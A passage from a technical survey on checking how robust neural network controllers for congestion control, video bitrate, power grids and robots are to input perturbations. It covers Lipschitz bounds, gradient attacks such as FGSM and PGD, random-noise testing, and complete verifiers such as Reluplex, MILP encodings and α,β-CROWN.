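Finding L exactly can take a lot of computation, so researchers often use an upper bound. Shamrai's background section gives a standard one, which multiplies the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input. For L-infinity perturbations, each layer's factor is its largest row sum of absolute weights. The worked policy has three hidden neurons, ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − 0.53), with output weights of 2, −1 and −20. The largest row sums in its two layers are 1 and 23, so the bound is 23, while the exact L is 19. The bound is too high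 because it adds the absolute values of the slopes 2 and −20 for x₁, which partly cancel in the network. The excess can multiply in a network with more layers.

The robustness radius is a distance in the input, not a ratio. For a continuous output, it is the largest ε at which the worst change in the output stays within the tolerance d. In the worked policy, the radius is 0.033 for d = 0.1 and 0.042 for d = 0.2. If the only requirement is that the policy must not switch from raising the rate to cutting it, the radius is 0.0579.

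Two policies can have the same gain but very different radii. Suppose two linear policies both have a gain of 3, and their outputs for the unperturbed input are 0.5 and 0.05. The first output changes sign at a perturbation of about 0.167, and the second at about 0.017.

### Estimating the radius from two logits

Suppose a controller chooses action a over action b because a has the higher logit, 1.000 compared with 0.990. The logit margin is m = z_a − z_b = 0.010.

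Let g be the gradient of the margin, so that gᵢ is how fast the margin changes with feature i. For a small perturbation s,

m(x + s) ≈ m(x) + Σᵢ gᵢsᵢ.

The perturbation that lowers the margin most moves each feature by the full ε against the sign of its slope. The margin is then about m(x) − ε Σᵢ |gᵢ|, which reaches zero at

ε ≈ m(x) / Σᵢ |gᵢ|.

The estimated radius is therefore the logit margin divided by the L1 norm of the gradient of the logit difference. Suppose the input has two features, with slopes of (3, −1) for z_a and (−2, 1) for z_b. The gradient of the difference is (5, −2), which has an L1 norm of 7, so a margin of 0.010 gives an estimated radius of 0.010/7, or about 0.0014. Lowering the first feature and raising the second by this amount brings both logits to about 0.994. Each logit has moved by less than 0.006, but any further step in the same direction changes the action.

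With more than two actions, the tester repeats the calculation for every rival to the chosen action and takes the smallest result, which doesn't always come from the runner-up. For example, a third action that trails by 0.020 but has a gradient norm of 40 overtakes the chosen action at a perturbation size of 0.0005, well before b.

By the same formula, if the margin has a slope of 0.2 in each of Pensieve's 25 features, changing one feature gives a gain of 0.2 and changing all 25 together gives a gain of 5.

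This estimate is exact only if the network stays linear all the way to the decision boundary. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, check this by dividing the absolute value of each hidden neuron's weighted sum by the norm of that sum's gradient. The smallest result is the distance to the edge of the linear region around the input. The estimate is exact if it is no greater than this distance. Otherwise, this distance is still a guaranteed lower bound on the radius.

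In the worked policy, the nearest bend is 0.03 away and the linear estimate is 0.167, so the method's guarantee covers only perturbations up to 0.03. Croce and his colleagues found that normally trained networks have linear regions too small for a meaningful guarantee. They then trained image classifiers to have larger regions, and on some datasets could compute the exact smallest decision-changing perturbation for up to 99% of test images. This training does not help with testing an existing controller, because its linear regions are already fixed.

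Dividing the margin by a Lipschitz constant instead of a local slope gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on linearity. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) divides each rival's margin by the Lipschitz constant of the logit difference and takes the smallest result. The margin must stay inside a double cone that opens from its value at x with slopes of +L and −L, so the decision is safe until the lower edge reaches zero. If L is much larger than the slopes near x, this guarantee is very conservative. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) and *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) therefore use a local constant that only has to hold near x.

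*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) combines the local gradient with a bound on how far the function can depart from its linear approximation. In the worked policy, the linear part changes the output by at most 3ε and the bend adds at most 20(ε − 0.03). Together they reach 0.5 at ε = 0.048. If the output of 0.5 serves as the margin of "raise" over "cut", the methods compare as follows:

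| Method | Radius | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| Margin ÷ local gradient norm (3) | 0.167 | No |
| Margin ÷ layer-by-layer bound (23) | 0.022 | Yes |
| Margin ÷ Lipschitz constant (19) | 0.026 | Yes |
| Distance to the nearest bend | 0.030 | Yes |
| Local gradient plus a bound on its error | 0.048 | Yes |
| Exact calculation | 0.058 | Yes |

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* also describes CLEVER, a method that samples gradients around x and estimates the local constant from the largest ones. This takes less computation than calculating a bound, but the estimate isn't guaranteed. If every sample lies within 0.03 of (0.5, 0.5), every gradient has a norm of 3, and the division gives 0.167 again. One can trust such a result at most up to the distance the samples cover.

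### When a change in the decision is correct

A small radius isn't necessarily a defect, since a useful policy needs boundaries and some inputs will lie close to them.

A large response can also be the right one. In *CCLab*, Chen and colleagues also trained attackers to vary the link's capacity. The most damaging attacks lowered link use by 12 percentage points for the learned controller Orca and 7 for Canopy, also learned, but by 17 to 30 for four hand-written rules. The learned controllers adjusted the congestion window more drastically and followed the changing capacity more precisely, so smoother adjustment does not seem to explain their smaller losses. Because the capacity really had changed, these results are only weak evidence about how learned controllers respond to measurement errors.

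In theory, too, a large change in output can be almost harmless. Suppose the expected reward of each action varies continuously with the input. Where the best action switches from one to another, the two must then have the same expected reward. An optimal policy could jump from 4300 to 300 kilobits per second there, and a slightly wrong measurement would barely reduce the expected reward. But a trained network only approximates the best policy and may switch actions at the wrong input. One of the two actions could then be much worse than the other, and a tester can't tell this from the change in output alone. A tester with a simulator can run both actions from the same state and compare the rewards.

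When the actions have a natural order, the tolerance d removes much of the objection, because a useful policy can then satisfy the definition over its whole input range. Suppose a video policy uses one feature to choose among six bitrates, moving up one level at each boundary, and neighboring boundaries are 0.15 apart. With d = 1, the policy satisfies the definition at every input for any ε up to 0.15, because no such perturbation can cross two boundaries.

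Izza and Marques-Silva object to tolerances in classification, where two outputs can be numerically close and still stand for different classes. Their objection matters little for bitrates or sending rates, which are quantities, but more for a controller that chooses between routes, since route 2 isn't halfway between routes 1 and 3.

*Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) gives two definitions of robustness that don't require the actions to be ordered. Relaxed top-K robustness requires that, for some k up to K, the set of actions with the k highest logits stays the same under the perturbation. With K = 2, the two leading actions can switch places if no third action can displace either of them, even if the two are 300 and 4300 kilobits per second. Affinity robustness also requires the unchanged set to fit inside a group of actions that the engineer has declared interchangeable,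 such as two routes over the same cable.

Affinity robustness can still be too strict for ordered actions. Suppose a player chooses bitrate 1200, and the logits for 750 and 1850 are nearly as high. If the groups are pairs of neighboring bitrates, the policy can fail because the second-highest logit may change from one neighbor to the other, and no pair contains all three bitrates. With d = 1, the policy passes because every possible switch is to a neighboring level.

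Afzal, Gupta and colleagues measured how often the strict definition rejects a reasonable change in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025). They ran a verifier on image classifiers and treated a changed label as acceptable if about 30% of a group of other classifiers agreed with it. With ε = 0.03, the verifier found 695 counterexamples for one network that reads handwritten digits. The other classifiers accepted 48 of the new labels (6.9%), and a manual check raised the number to 79, or 11.4% (the paper gives 12.86%, which doesn't match its counts). For a network that classifies photographs of objects, the manual figure was 35 out of 615, or 5.7%. Most of the counterexamples were therefore real errors by human judgment.

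These rates don't carry over to network controllers, because the right action for each input isn't known. A tester could use a vote among several separately trained controllers to decide which actions are acceptable, but controllers trained on the same simulator may make the same mistakes.

Zangooei and colleagues suggest a more direct remedy. If a counterexample is desired behavior, the engineer can narrow the ranges of inputs and perturbations so that the property no longer covers it. For example, a rule that lower bandwidth should mean a lower sending rate could exclude cases in which every measurement except the latest shows bandwidth rising. The engineer has to judge each case, and excluding too many can let a faulty controller pass.

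## Random perturbations, worst-case search and proof

Tests differ greatly in how well they find counterexamples. Let Δ(ε) be the largest change in output that any perturbation of size up to ε can cause at a fixed input. A policy is locally robust at that input if Δ(ε) is no larger than the tolerance d.

If one perturbed input changes the output by 0.3, then Δ(ε) is at least 0.3, however the tester chose that perturbation. More runs can raise this lower bound, but they can't show that no larger change exists. A proof gives an upper bound by covering every perturbation up to ε, showing, for instance, that none changes the output by more than 0.8. In this example, the single run shows that the policy is not robust for d = 0.2, and the proof shows that it is robust for d = 1. Neither result is enough for d = 0.5, so the tester needs to find a perturbation that causes a larger change or prove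 a lower upper bound.

### Random noise in many dimensions

Take a policy whose output is the sum of 25 features, each with a weight of 1. The worst perturbation raises every feature by ε, which changes the output by 25ε. Uniform noise instead draws each feature's change independently between −ε and ε, with variance ε²/3. The variances add up, so the root-mean-square change in the output is

√(25 × ε²/3) ≈ 2.9ε.

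Most of the rises and falls cancel, so the worst case is 8.7 times as large as this typical change. The largest change found grows slowly with the number of samples. It is typically about 8ε among 100 random perturbations and about 14ε among a million, still little more than half of the true maximum of 25ε. Moving every feature by the full ε in a random direction raises the typical change to 5ε, but only two of the 33.5 million sign combinations reach the maximum.

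With n equal weights, the worst change is √(3n) times the root-mean-square change. The ratio is 2.4 for two features, 5.2 for the Aurora network with nine inputs and 9.5 for the one with 30. If the output depends on only one feature, the ratio is 1.7 however many features the input has. Random noise therefore understates the worst case most for a policy that responds to many features at once.

Real measurement errors aren't always independent. An error that shifts all of Aurora's latency ratios together can come much closer to the worst case than uniform noise does.

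### What a clean random test establishes

Random sampling can miss a violation even when the input has only two features. In the worked policy with a bend, the output at the fixed input is 0.5, and at ε = 0.06 a perturbation makes it negative if 18s₁ + s₂ > 1.1. These perturbations form a thin triangle in one corner of the allowed square and cover 0.31% of its area. The chance that 100 random samples all miss the triangle is 0.9969¹⁰⁰, or about 73%. A tester would need about 970 samples for a 95% chance of hitting it.

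The same calculation in reverse gives the rule of three. If a share p of perturbations fails, N independent samples all pass with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. This probability falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, so after N samples without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the failing share is below 3/N. For 100 samples the limit is 3%, and the worked policy's failing share is below it. But a policy with no failing perturbations would also pass all 100 samples, and no finite N brings the limit to zero.

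Engineers sometimes need to know the share of perturbations that make a controller fail. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) calls a measure of this kind the adversarial density and presents an algorithm, PROVERO, that certifies it with high confidence, including in cases where existing verifiers gave no conclusive answer. If the errors in a controller's input were uniform and independent, a density of 0.31% would mean that about one decision in 324 at that input goes wrong, but this low rate would not protect against an adversary who searches for the perturbations that cause failure.

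### Searching with the gradient

A search for a damaging perturbation is called an attack, even if the tester is only looking for faults. Most attacks follow the gradient. Let J be the quantity that the tester wants to increase, such as −π if the aim is to make the output fall. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step:

s = ε · sign(∇J(x))

Each feature moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises J at x. For the policy with 25 equal weights, this finds the exact worst case in a single step. In a nonlinear network the slopes change along the way, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

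xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇J(xₖ)))

Here α is the step size, for example ε/10, and Π moves any feature more than ε from its original value back to that limit.

The tester has to compute J from the logits, because the action that argmax selects is constant except at a decision boundary, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction. Suppose Pensieve chooses 1200 kilobits per second and the tolerance is one level. A suitable J is the largest logit among the bitrates outside the tolerance (300, 2850 and 4300) minus the largest among those within it (750, 1200 and 1850). If J is positive, the attack has found a violation. For a continuous output, an attack that uses the squared change as J never moves if it starts exactly at x, because the square has a slope of zero where the change is zero.

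### Why a failed attack is weak evidence

At the worked policy's fixed input, the output's slopes in the two features are 2 and −1, so a gradient attack to lower the output decreases the first feature and increases the second. At ε = 0.06 the attack ends with an output of 0.32, and more steps don't help because the slopes are constant on that side of the bend. The attack misses the violation, which is in the corner where both features increase, because the ReLU that causes it is inactive at the starting point and contributes nothing to the gradient there.

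Starting the attack from random points inside the allowed square fixes this. A quarter of the square lies beyond the bend, where the slopes are −18 and −1, and from any point there the attack reaches the corner, where the output is −0.04. An attack with ten random starts fails to find the violation about 6% of the time, while ten random samples without gradient steps miss it about 97% of the time. If the steep region filled only a thousandth of the square, most attacks with ten starts would fail too.

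Even much stronger searches can miss counterexamples. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained networks with counterexamples planted at known positions, ran strong attacks, and counted a counterexample as hidden only if every attack missed it. Of the 26 networks, 22 contained at least seven hidden counterexamples. Most lay very close to a decision boundary, so only a tiny part of the allowed set violated the property. These networks were built to be difficult, so they don't show how often a controller has hidden violations that nobody planted.

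Standard attacks can also fail because they optimize the wrong objective. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) used PGD with 100 steps and ε = 0.05 to attack learned controllers that charge and discharge a building's battery. Against a controller with a continuous output y, a standard attack turned charging into discharging, or the reverse, in 27% of decisions. When they made the attack treat the output as a choice between two values, y and −y, it pushed directly towards the opposite sign, and the share of reversals rose to 95.7%.

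When Broda-Milian and colleagues attacked a controller with 20 discrete actions by comparing its largest charging logit with its largest discharging logit, reversals rose from 4.2% to 26.1%, with the same perturbation limit and number of steps. A tester who ran only the first attack would have underestimated the reversal rate at least sixfold, since 26.1% is itself a lower bound. Other attacks, which counted any change of action as a success, altered about 99% of the discrete controller's actions but barely raised the building's electricity use, from 0.88 to between 0.91 and 0.93 of its level without a controller. Broda-Milian and colleagues explain that many of these changes only moved the battery to a slightly different rate of charge. An attack used to estimate Δ(ε) therefore has to search for large changes rather than stop at the first change it finds.

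The way a network is trained can make its gradients a poor guide for an attack. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. The action was to choose a label, a correct label earned a reward of 1, and half of the training actions were random. They compared these classifiers with others of the same design trained with ordinary supervised learning. They ran PGD on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and limited the perturbation's Euclidean length to 7.0. Under this attack, the supervised classifier labelled 5% of the images correctly, and the reinforcement-learned one 56%.

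This apparently large gain in robustness nearly disappeared under other attacks. Perturbations computed on the supervised classifier reduced the reinforcement-learned classifier's accuracy to 8%. The two classifiers performed almost equally in one of the main tests with AutoAttack, a set of stronger attacks (15.4% against 16.7%), and under Square Attack, which uses no gradients (11.6% against 12.0%). Under PGD with an L-infinity limit, the gap never exceeded four percentage points.

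Their measurements suggest that the cause is how the gradient changes direction between PGD steps. Consecutive gradients pointed in similar directions on the supervised classifier, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the similarity was about −0.2 on the reinforcement-learned classifier, so each step partly undid the one before. They conclude that training with reinforcement learning makes damaging perturbations harder to find but does not remove them.

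Their own figures confirm this by simple geometry. Each image has 3,072 values, so a perturbation that changes every value by at most 16/255 has a Euclidean length of at most 3.48. Such perturbations reduced the reinforcement-learned classifier to 4.2% accuracy. Yet PGD with a Euclidean limit of 3.5, which allows all of them, left it at 65.5%. The attack had missed damaging perturbations for most of the images. (It was weak against the supervised classifier too, with 14.3% against 0.3%.)

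Zou and colleagues tested image classifiers, which make one decision per image, and no controllers. Aurora and Pensieve learned from long sequences of decisions, so it's an open question whether controllers have equally unstable gradients. Tests of network controllers also mostly use the L-infinity limit, where the effect was small. Still, a tester who finds nothing with PGD should at least try several random starts, a search without gradients, and perturbations that work on a second controller trained for the same task.

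### Random and worst-case perturbations of equal size

An early comparison comes from power grids. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, simulated voltage control on grids with 6 and 39 buses, the nodes where lines, generators and consumers connect. They trained controllers with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared them with model predictive control (MPC), which plans its actions with an explicit model of the grid. Perturbations were limited to 5% of the normalised measurements. The attack tried to change the action as much as possible, without access to the network's weights. It estimated each slope by running the controller with one measurement slightly higher and then slightly lower, and used the signs of the slopes in PGD. The average rewards over 200 test samples, where less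 negative is better, were:

| Grid | Controller | No perturbation | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 buses | MPC | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 6 buses | PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6 buses | A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 39 buses | MPC | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| 39 buses | PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39 buses | A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

On the larger grid, random noise improved the PPO controller's average reward, while the attack made it five times worse. The standard deviation under attack was 12.5, but with 200 independent samples, a gap of nearly 14 between the average rewards under noise and attack would be far too large to be due to chance. On the small grid, random noise alone considerably harmed the same kind of controller, so noise isn't always a mild test.

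The noise and the attack may not have been exactly equal in size, which weakens the comparison. Chen, Arnold and colleagues describe both as having the same Euclidean limit, but their attack formula limits each measurement separately.

Newer work on robots shows how much the quality of the search matters. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, perturbed the 34 inputs of learned controllers for two simulated four-legged robots, and averaged the reward over 20 runs:

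| Perturbation | Aliengo, ε = 0.025 | ANYmal, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | −1.5% | −1.1% |
| One gradient step (FGSM) | −13.0% | −17.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | −25.5% | −29.5% |
| Trained attacker (STAR) | −33.9% | −37.4% |

The percentages for ANYmal are calculated from the rewards in the paper. The paper's own percentages are too high because they divide by Aliengo's undisturbed reward. STAR is a neural network that learns which inputs to perturb to lower the reward over the whole run. A tester who had only the result from random perturbations would have called both controllers insensitive. The percentages measure loss of reward, not changes in single actions.

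Unlike random noise, an attack usually moves every feature by the full ε and chooses the direction. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) separates these two effects, although it perturbs a robot's actions and not its inputs. A policy for a simulated two-legged walker, trained with random noise on its actions, earned a reward of 4,366 without perturbation and 4,393 with uniform noise. Perturbations of the full size with random signs lowered this to 4,179. Two attacks that chose the perturbation by its estimated effect on future reward lowered it to 2,621 and 899. Nearly all of the loss under attack therefore came from the choice of direction, and training with noise protected the policy much less against these attacks than against noise.

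In *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), random perturbations with a radius of 0.05 changed the actions of a driving policy called IGCARL by no more than 0.15, but a few changes exceeded 0.2 for another policy, DARRL. The paper infers that DARRL's robustness to attacks does not carry over well to random noise. Robustness to the true worst case must carry over to random noise of the same size, because the largest change over all perturbations is at least as large as the change from any random one. If the attacks and the random noise had the same size limit, a larger change from noise than from any attack would mean that the attacks had missed the worst case. Testing random noise alongside an attack can detect this with little extra compute.

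### Bracketing the robustness radius

The bounds are reversed for the robustness radius. The smallest ε at which an attack has succeeded is an upper bound, and the largest ε at which a proof has succeeded is a lower bound. For example, a successful attack at ε = 0.06 and a proof at ε = 0.048 show that the radius is at least 0.048 and below 0.06.

A tester can use one binary search to tighten the upper bound on the robustness radius with attacks, and another to tighten the lower bound with proofs. The tester decreases ε after a successful attack or a failed proof, and increases it after a failed attack or a successful proof. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) describes this procedure for image classifiers, with PGD for the upper bound and a simplified linear model of the network for the lower bound. The most precise version of the linear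 model took so much computation that the researchers could bracket the radius for only ten samples from the image datasets.

For the worked policy, with a change of sign as the violation, the methods give these bounds:

| Method | Largest change at ε = 0.06 | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| PGD from the fixed input, lowering the output | at least 0.18 | at most 0.167 |
| PGD from random starts | at least 0.54 | at most 0.058 |
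| Local gradient plus a bound on its error | at most 0.78 | at least 0.048 |
| Lipschitz constant | at most 1.14 | at least 0.026 |
| Exact calculation | 0.54 | 0.0579 |

The better attack and the better proof place the radius between 0.048 and 0.058. With the weaker attack, the upper end rises to 0.167, and the interval alone doesn't show which end is far from the true radius. Here it was the upper end, which came from the attack, but for another network the attack could find the exact radius while the proof gives a lower bound that is far too small.

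The lower end also depends on a correct verifier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a version of SoundnessBench in which every property has a counterexample, so a verifier that reports a proof there probably has a bug. Rounding can also cause errors. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes four kinds of network with planted faults that appear only at a certain numerical precision or when a computer adds numbers in a certain order. MIPVerify, an established verifier, gave unsound results for three of them. There is no evidence that controllers contain such faults by accident, but a tester can guard against some errors by also running attacks below the proven radius. If even one attack succeeds there, and running the controller itself confirms it, the claimed proof does not hold for the controller as it runs.

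If the verifier is sound and complete, binary search can make the interval as narrow as the tester wants, given enough time.

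## How a verifier checks one input

A verifier checks whether any input x′, with every feature within ε of x, makes the policy's action differ from π(x) by more than d. It can't try these inputs one by one because there are infinitely many. If no such x′ exists, the policy is locally robust at x. Otherwise, the verifier returns one as a counterexample, which the tester can confirm by running the policy once.

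Because x is fixed, π(x) is a known number. For a continuous output, the verifier therefore checks separately whether the output can rise above π(x) + d and whether it can fall below π(x) − d. For a discrete set of actions, it checks whether any action outside the tolerance can have the largest logit.

### Interval propagation and splitting

Take the worked policy with a bend, π(x) = 2x₁ − x₂ − 20·ReLU(x₁ − 0.53), at the fixed input (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 0.5. Can a perturbation of up to 0.05 make the output negative? Interval propagation calculates a range for each quantity, in the order in which the network computes them:

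- x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0.45 and 0.55.
- x₁ − 0.53 lies between −0.08 and 0.02.
- ReLU(x₁ − 0.53) lies between 0 and 0.02.
- The output is at least 2 × 0.45 − 0.55 − 20 × 0.02 = −0.05 and at most 2 × 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.65.

The lower bound is negative, so this calculation can't rule out a change of sign. The true minimum is 0.15. The bound is too low because x₁ appears twice in the formula, and to reach −0.05, x₁ would have to be 0.45 in the first term and 0.55 inside the ReLU.

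The verifier can remove this error by splitting the problem into two cases. If the ReLU is inactive, x₁ is at most 0.53 and the output is 2x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.35. If it is active, the output is 10.6 − 18x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.15. Every allowed input belongs to one of the two cases, so the output is always positive, which proves the property.

Interval propagation on its own is an incomplete verifier, because it can fail to prove a property that holds. For this policy, its lower bound is 1.1 − 23ε once ε exceeds 0.03, so it proves the sign only up to ε = 0.0478, although the robustness radius is 0.0579. A verifier can return "proved", "counterexample found" or "inconclusive" (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*), but a complete verifier never returns "inconclusive".

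Many complete verifiers work by branch and bound, which repeats the split above as often as necessary. In De Palma and colleagues' version, the verifier starts with the whole problem and does the following for each open subproblem:

1. Run an attack. If it finds a counterexample, stop.
2. Calculate a lower bound on the margin by which the original action wins. If the bound is positive, close the subproblem.
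3. Otherwise, pick a ReLU that could still be active or inactive, and replace the subproblem with one for each case.

The verifier has proved the property when no subproblem is left. The procedure must eventually end because a network has finitely many ReLUs. Once the verifier has fixed the state of each one, the output is a linear function of the input, which the verifier can minimise exactly. In practice users set a time limit, so a verifier that is complete in theory can still return an inconclusive answer.

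A verifier can also split the range of an input feature. If it cuts the range of x₁ in half at 0.5, interval propagation gives lower bounds of 0.35 and 0.05 on the two halves, which again proves the property. De Palma and colleagues prefer to split on ReLUs because this works better for networks with many input features.

When a controller chooses from a menu of actions, a verifier can prove more by bounding the difference between two logits than by bounding each logit separately. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) works through a network with two hidden neurons, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and two logits, z₀ = h₁ + h₂ + 0.5 and z₁ = 2h₁ − h₂ − 1. The fixed input is (0.3, 0.4), and each input value can change by up to ε = 0.3. Interval propagation puts z₀ between 0.6 and 2.3 and z₁ between −1.3 and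 1.6. These ranges overlap, so they don't show which logit is larger. But z₀ can equal 0.6 only when h₁ is 0.1, and z₁ can equal 1.6 only when h₁ is 1.3, so the two can't happen at the same input. The difference z₀ − z₁ is −h₁ + 2h₂ + 1.5, which is at least −1.3 + 0 + 1.5 = 0.2, so the network chooses the first action for every input in the allowed range.

### The network as a mixed-integer program

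Instead of writing their own search, Dethise and colleagues translate the query for CPLEX, a general-purpose solver. CPLEX takes a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. A network's weighted sums are linear already, but a ReLU is not. For y = ReLU(Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ + b), the encoding adds a variable s and an indicator variable q, which must be 0 or 1:

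y = Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ + b + s, with y ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

q = 1 ⇒ s = 0

q = 0 ⇒ y = 0

If q = 1, the neuron is active and y equals the weighted sum. If q = 0, the neuron outputs 0 and s equals the amount by which the sum falls below 0. For example, a sum of −2 gives q = 0, y = 0 and s = 2. The paper prints a minus sign before s, but with that sign a negative sum would have no solution. The solver also uses branch and bound. It first lets each q take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier, and then tries q = 0 and q = 1 separately where necessary.

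Argmax needs indicator variables too. To say that logit zᵢ is the largest of m logits, Dethise and colleagues introduce a variable pⱼ for every action j:

pⱼ = 1 exactly when zᵢ ≥ zⱼ, and Σⱼ pⱼ = m

The sum can equal m only if zᵢ is at least as large as every logit. Their robustness query requires some other logit to be larger than the original action's, so any solution is a counterexample. With a tolerance of one level, the query would instead require some bitrate outside the tolerance to have the largest logit. The encoding omits softmax, which preserves the order of the logits. It also counts a tie in favor of action i, whereas the deployed code may break ties by position in the menu.

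Some inputs can take only certain values. Pensieve's last bitrate, for instance, is always one of six. If the allowed values are c₁ to c_k, the encoding adds one indicator per value:

pᵢ = 1 exactly when x = cᵢ, and Σᵢ pᵢ = 1

When ε is too small to reach a neighboring bitrate, these constraints fix the feature at its original value. Continuous features have lower and upper limits because throughput can't be negative and a player can't buffer more video than its memory holds. These limits exclude impossible inputs and speed up the search.

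Dethise and colleagues' tool can also derive the limits from a dataset. If a feature takes only a few distinct values in the data, the tool treats it as discrete. Otherwise, it uses the lowest and highest values as limits. This is convenient, but the proof may cover fewer inputs as a result. For example, if the highest throughput in the data is 6 megabits per second, the proof does not cover a connection that reaches 8.

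The opposite error, including impossible inputs, is less serious, because a proof that covers them along with all the possible inputs is still valid. Dethise and colleagues note that the automatic method can miss constraints that involve several features. In Pensieve, for example, a chunk's throughput multiplied by its download time should equal its size, but a linear program can't express this product exactly. Without this constraint, the verifier may return a counterexample that no video player could encounter.

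### Reluplex and Marabou

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a solver of the same name for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). Such a solver searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. It returns "satisfiable" if it finds such values, which here form a counterexample, and "unsatisfiable" if none exist, which proves that there is no counterexample.

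Reluplex extends simplex, a standard algorithm for linear problems. Simplex gives every variable a value, finds one outside its limits, and corrects it while keeping all the equations true. Reluplex stores each ReLU as two variables, one for the weighted sum and one for the output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then corrects these violations in the same way that simplex corrects variables outside their limits.

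Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x and two hidden neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), whose sum is the output. The query is whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at 0 and proceeds as follows:

1. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
2. The output must equal the sum of the two neurons, so the first neuron's output also becomes 0.5.
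3. The first neuron's weighted sum is still 0, which contradicts its output, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5.
4. That sum is simply x, so x becomes 0.5. The second neuron's sum becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0.

All conditions now hold, so x = 0.5 is the answer. Reluplex found it without splitting on either ReLU. Katz and colleagues' implementation splits on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. After each split, it recalculates the limits on other variables, which often shows that more ReLUs must be active or must be inactive. They often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others.

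"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" compares Reluplex with the general solver Gurobi on eight simple queries about networks with 300 ReLUs. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. Gurobi answered three in about a second each and timed out after four hours on the other five. According to its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split. This supports the idea of postponing splits, but all eight queries had a counterexample, so the comparison is little evidence of how fast either program proves that none exists. Both kinds of solver have also changed since 2017.

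Marabou is the successor to Reluplex. Like Reluplex, it repairs first and splits later, but it also accepts other functions made of straight pieces, such as the maximum of several values.

### Linear bounds and α,β-CROWN

CROWN also calculates bounds for each neuron, as interval propagation does, but its bounds are linear formulas in the inputs and not just numbers. Suppose a ReLU's weighted sum v lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. CROWN encloses the ReLU between two straight lines:

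λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), where λ is any number from 0 to 1

In the worked policy at ε = 0.05, v is x₁ − 0.53, l is −0.08 and u is 0.02. The upper line is 0.2v + 0.016, or 0.2x₁ − 0.09. Substituting it for the ReLU gives

π(x) ≥ 2x₁ − x₂ − 20(0.2x₁ − 0.09) = 1.8 − 2x₁ − x₂.

This formula contains x₁ only once, and its minimum is 0.15, so CROWN proves the property without a split. The bound is exact here because the upper line touches the ReLU at both ends of its range, and the output is lowest at one of those ends. In a larger network, the gaps between the lines and the ReLUs add up, and the bound is usually below the true minimum.

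In a network with several layers, CROWN substitutes the formulas backwards, layer by layer, until only input features remain. Terms that refer to the same feature can cancel along the way. In Singh and colleagues' example, this lowers the upper bound on z₀ from 2.3 to 2.05.

The upper bound on the worked policy's output depends on λ, the slope of the lower line. With λ = 0, the bound is 0.65, the same as with intervals. With λ = 1, it is 2.05, and with λ = 0.1, it is 0.61, the true maximum. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a program can adjust the slopes without risking a false proof. α-CROWN does this by gradient descent, for all ReLUs at once, on a graphics processor.

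After a split, the bound should also use the new condition. In the inactive case, the worked policy's output is 2x₁ − x₂, which could reach 0.65 if x₁ were 0.55. But x₁ is at most 0.53 in this case, so β(0.53 − x₁) is never negative for β ≥ 0. Adding this term to the output cannot lower it, so the maximum of the sum is still a valid upper bound. With β = 2, the sum is 1.06 − x₂, which is at most 0.61. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts both the slopes α (called λ above) and the multipliers β, and combines the resulting bounds with branch and bound.

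Reluplex tries to construct a counterexample, and proves the property if every attempt fails. α,β-CROWN tries to prove the property using bounds that are quick to compute, and relies on a separate attack to find counterexamples. Its calculations are mostly multiplications of large matrices, which graphics processors do very quickly, so it can process many subproblems at once. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, consider branch and bound with adjustable linear bounds the most effective approach at present.

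### Why larger perturbations take longer

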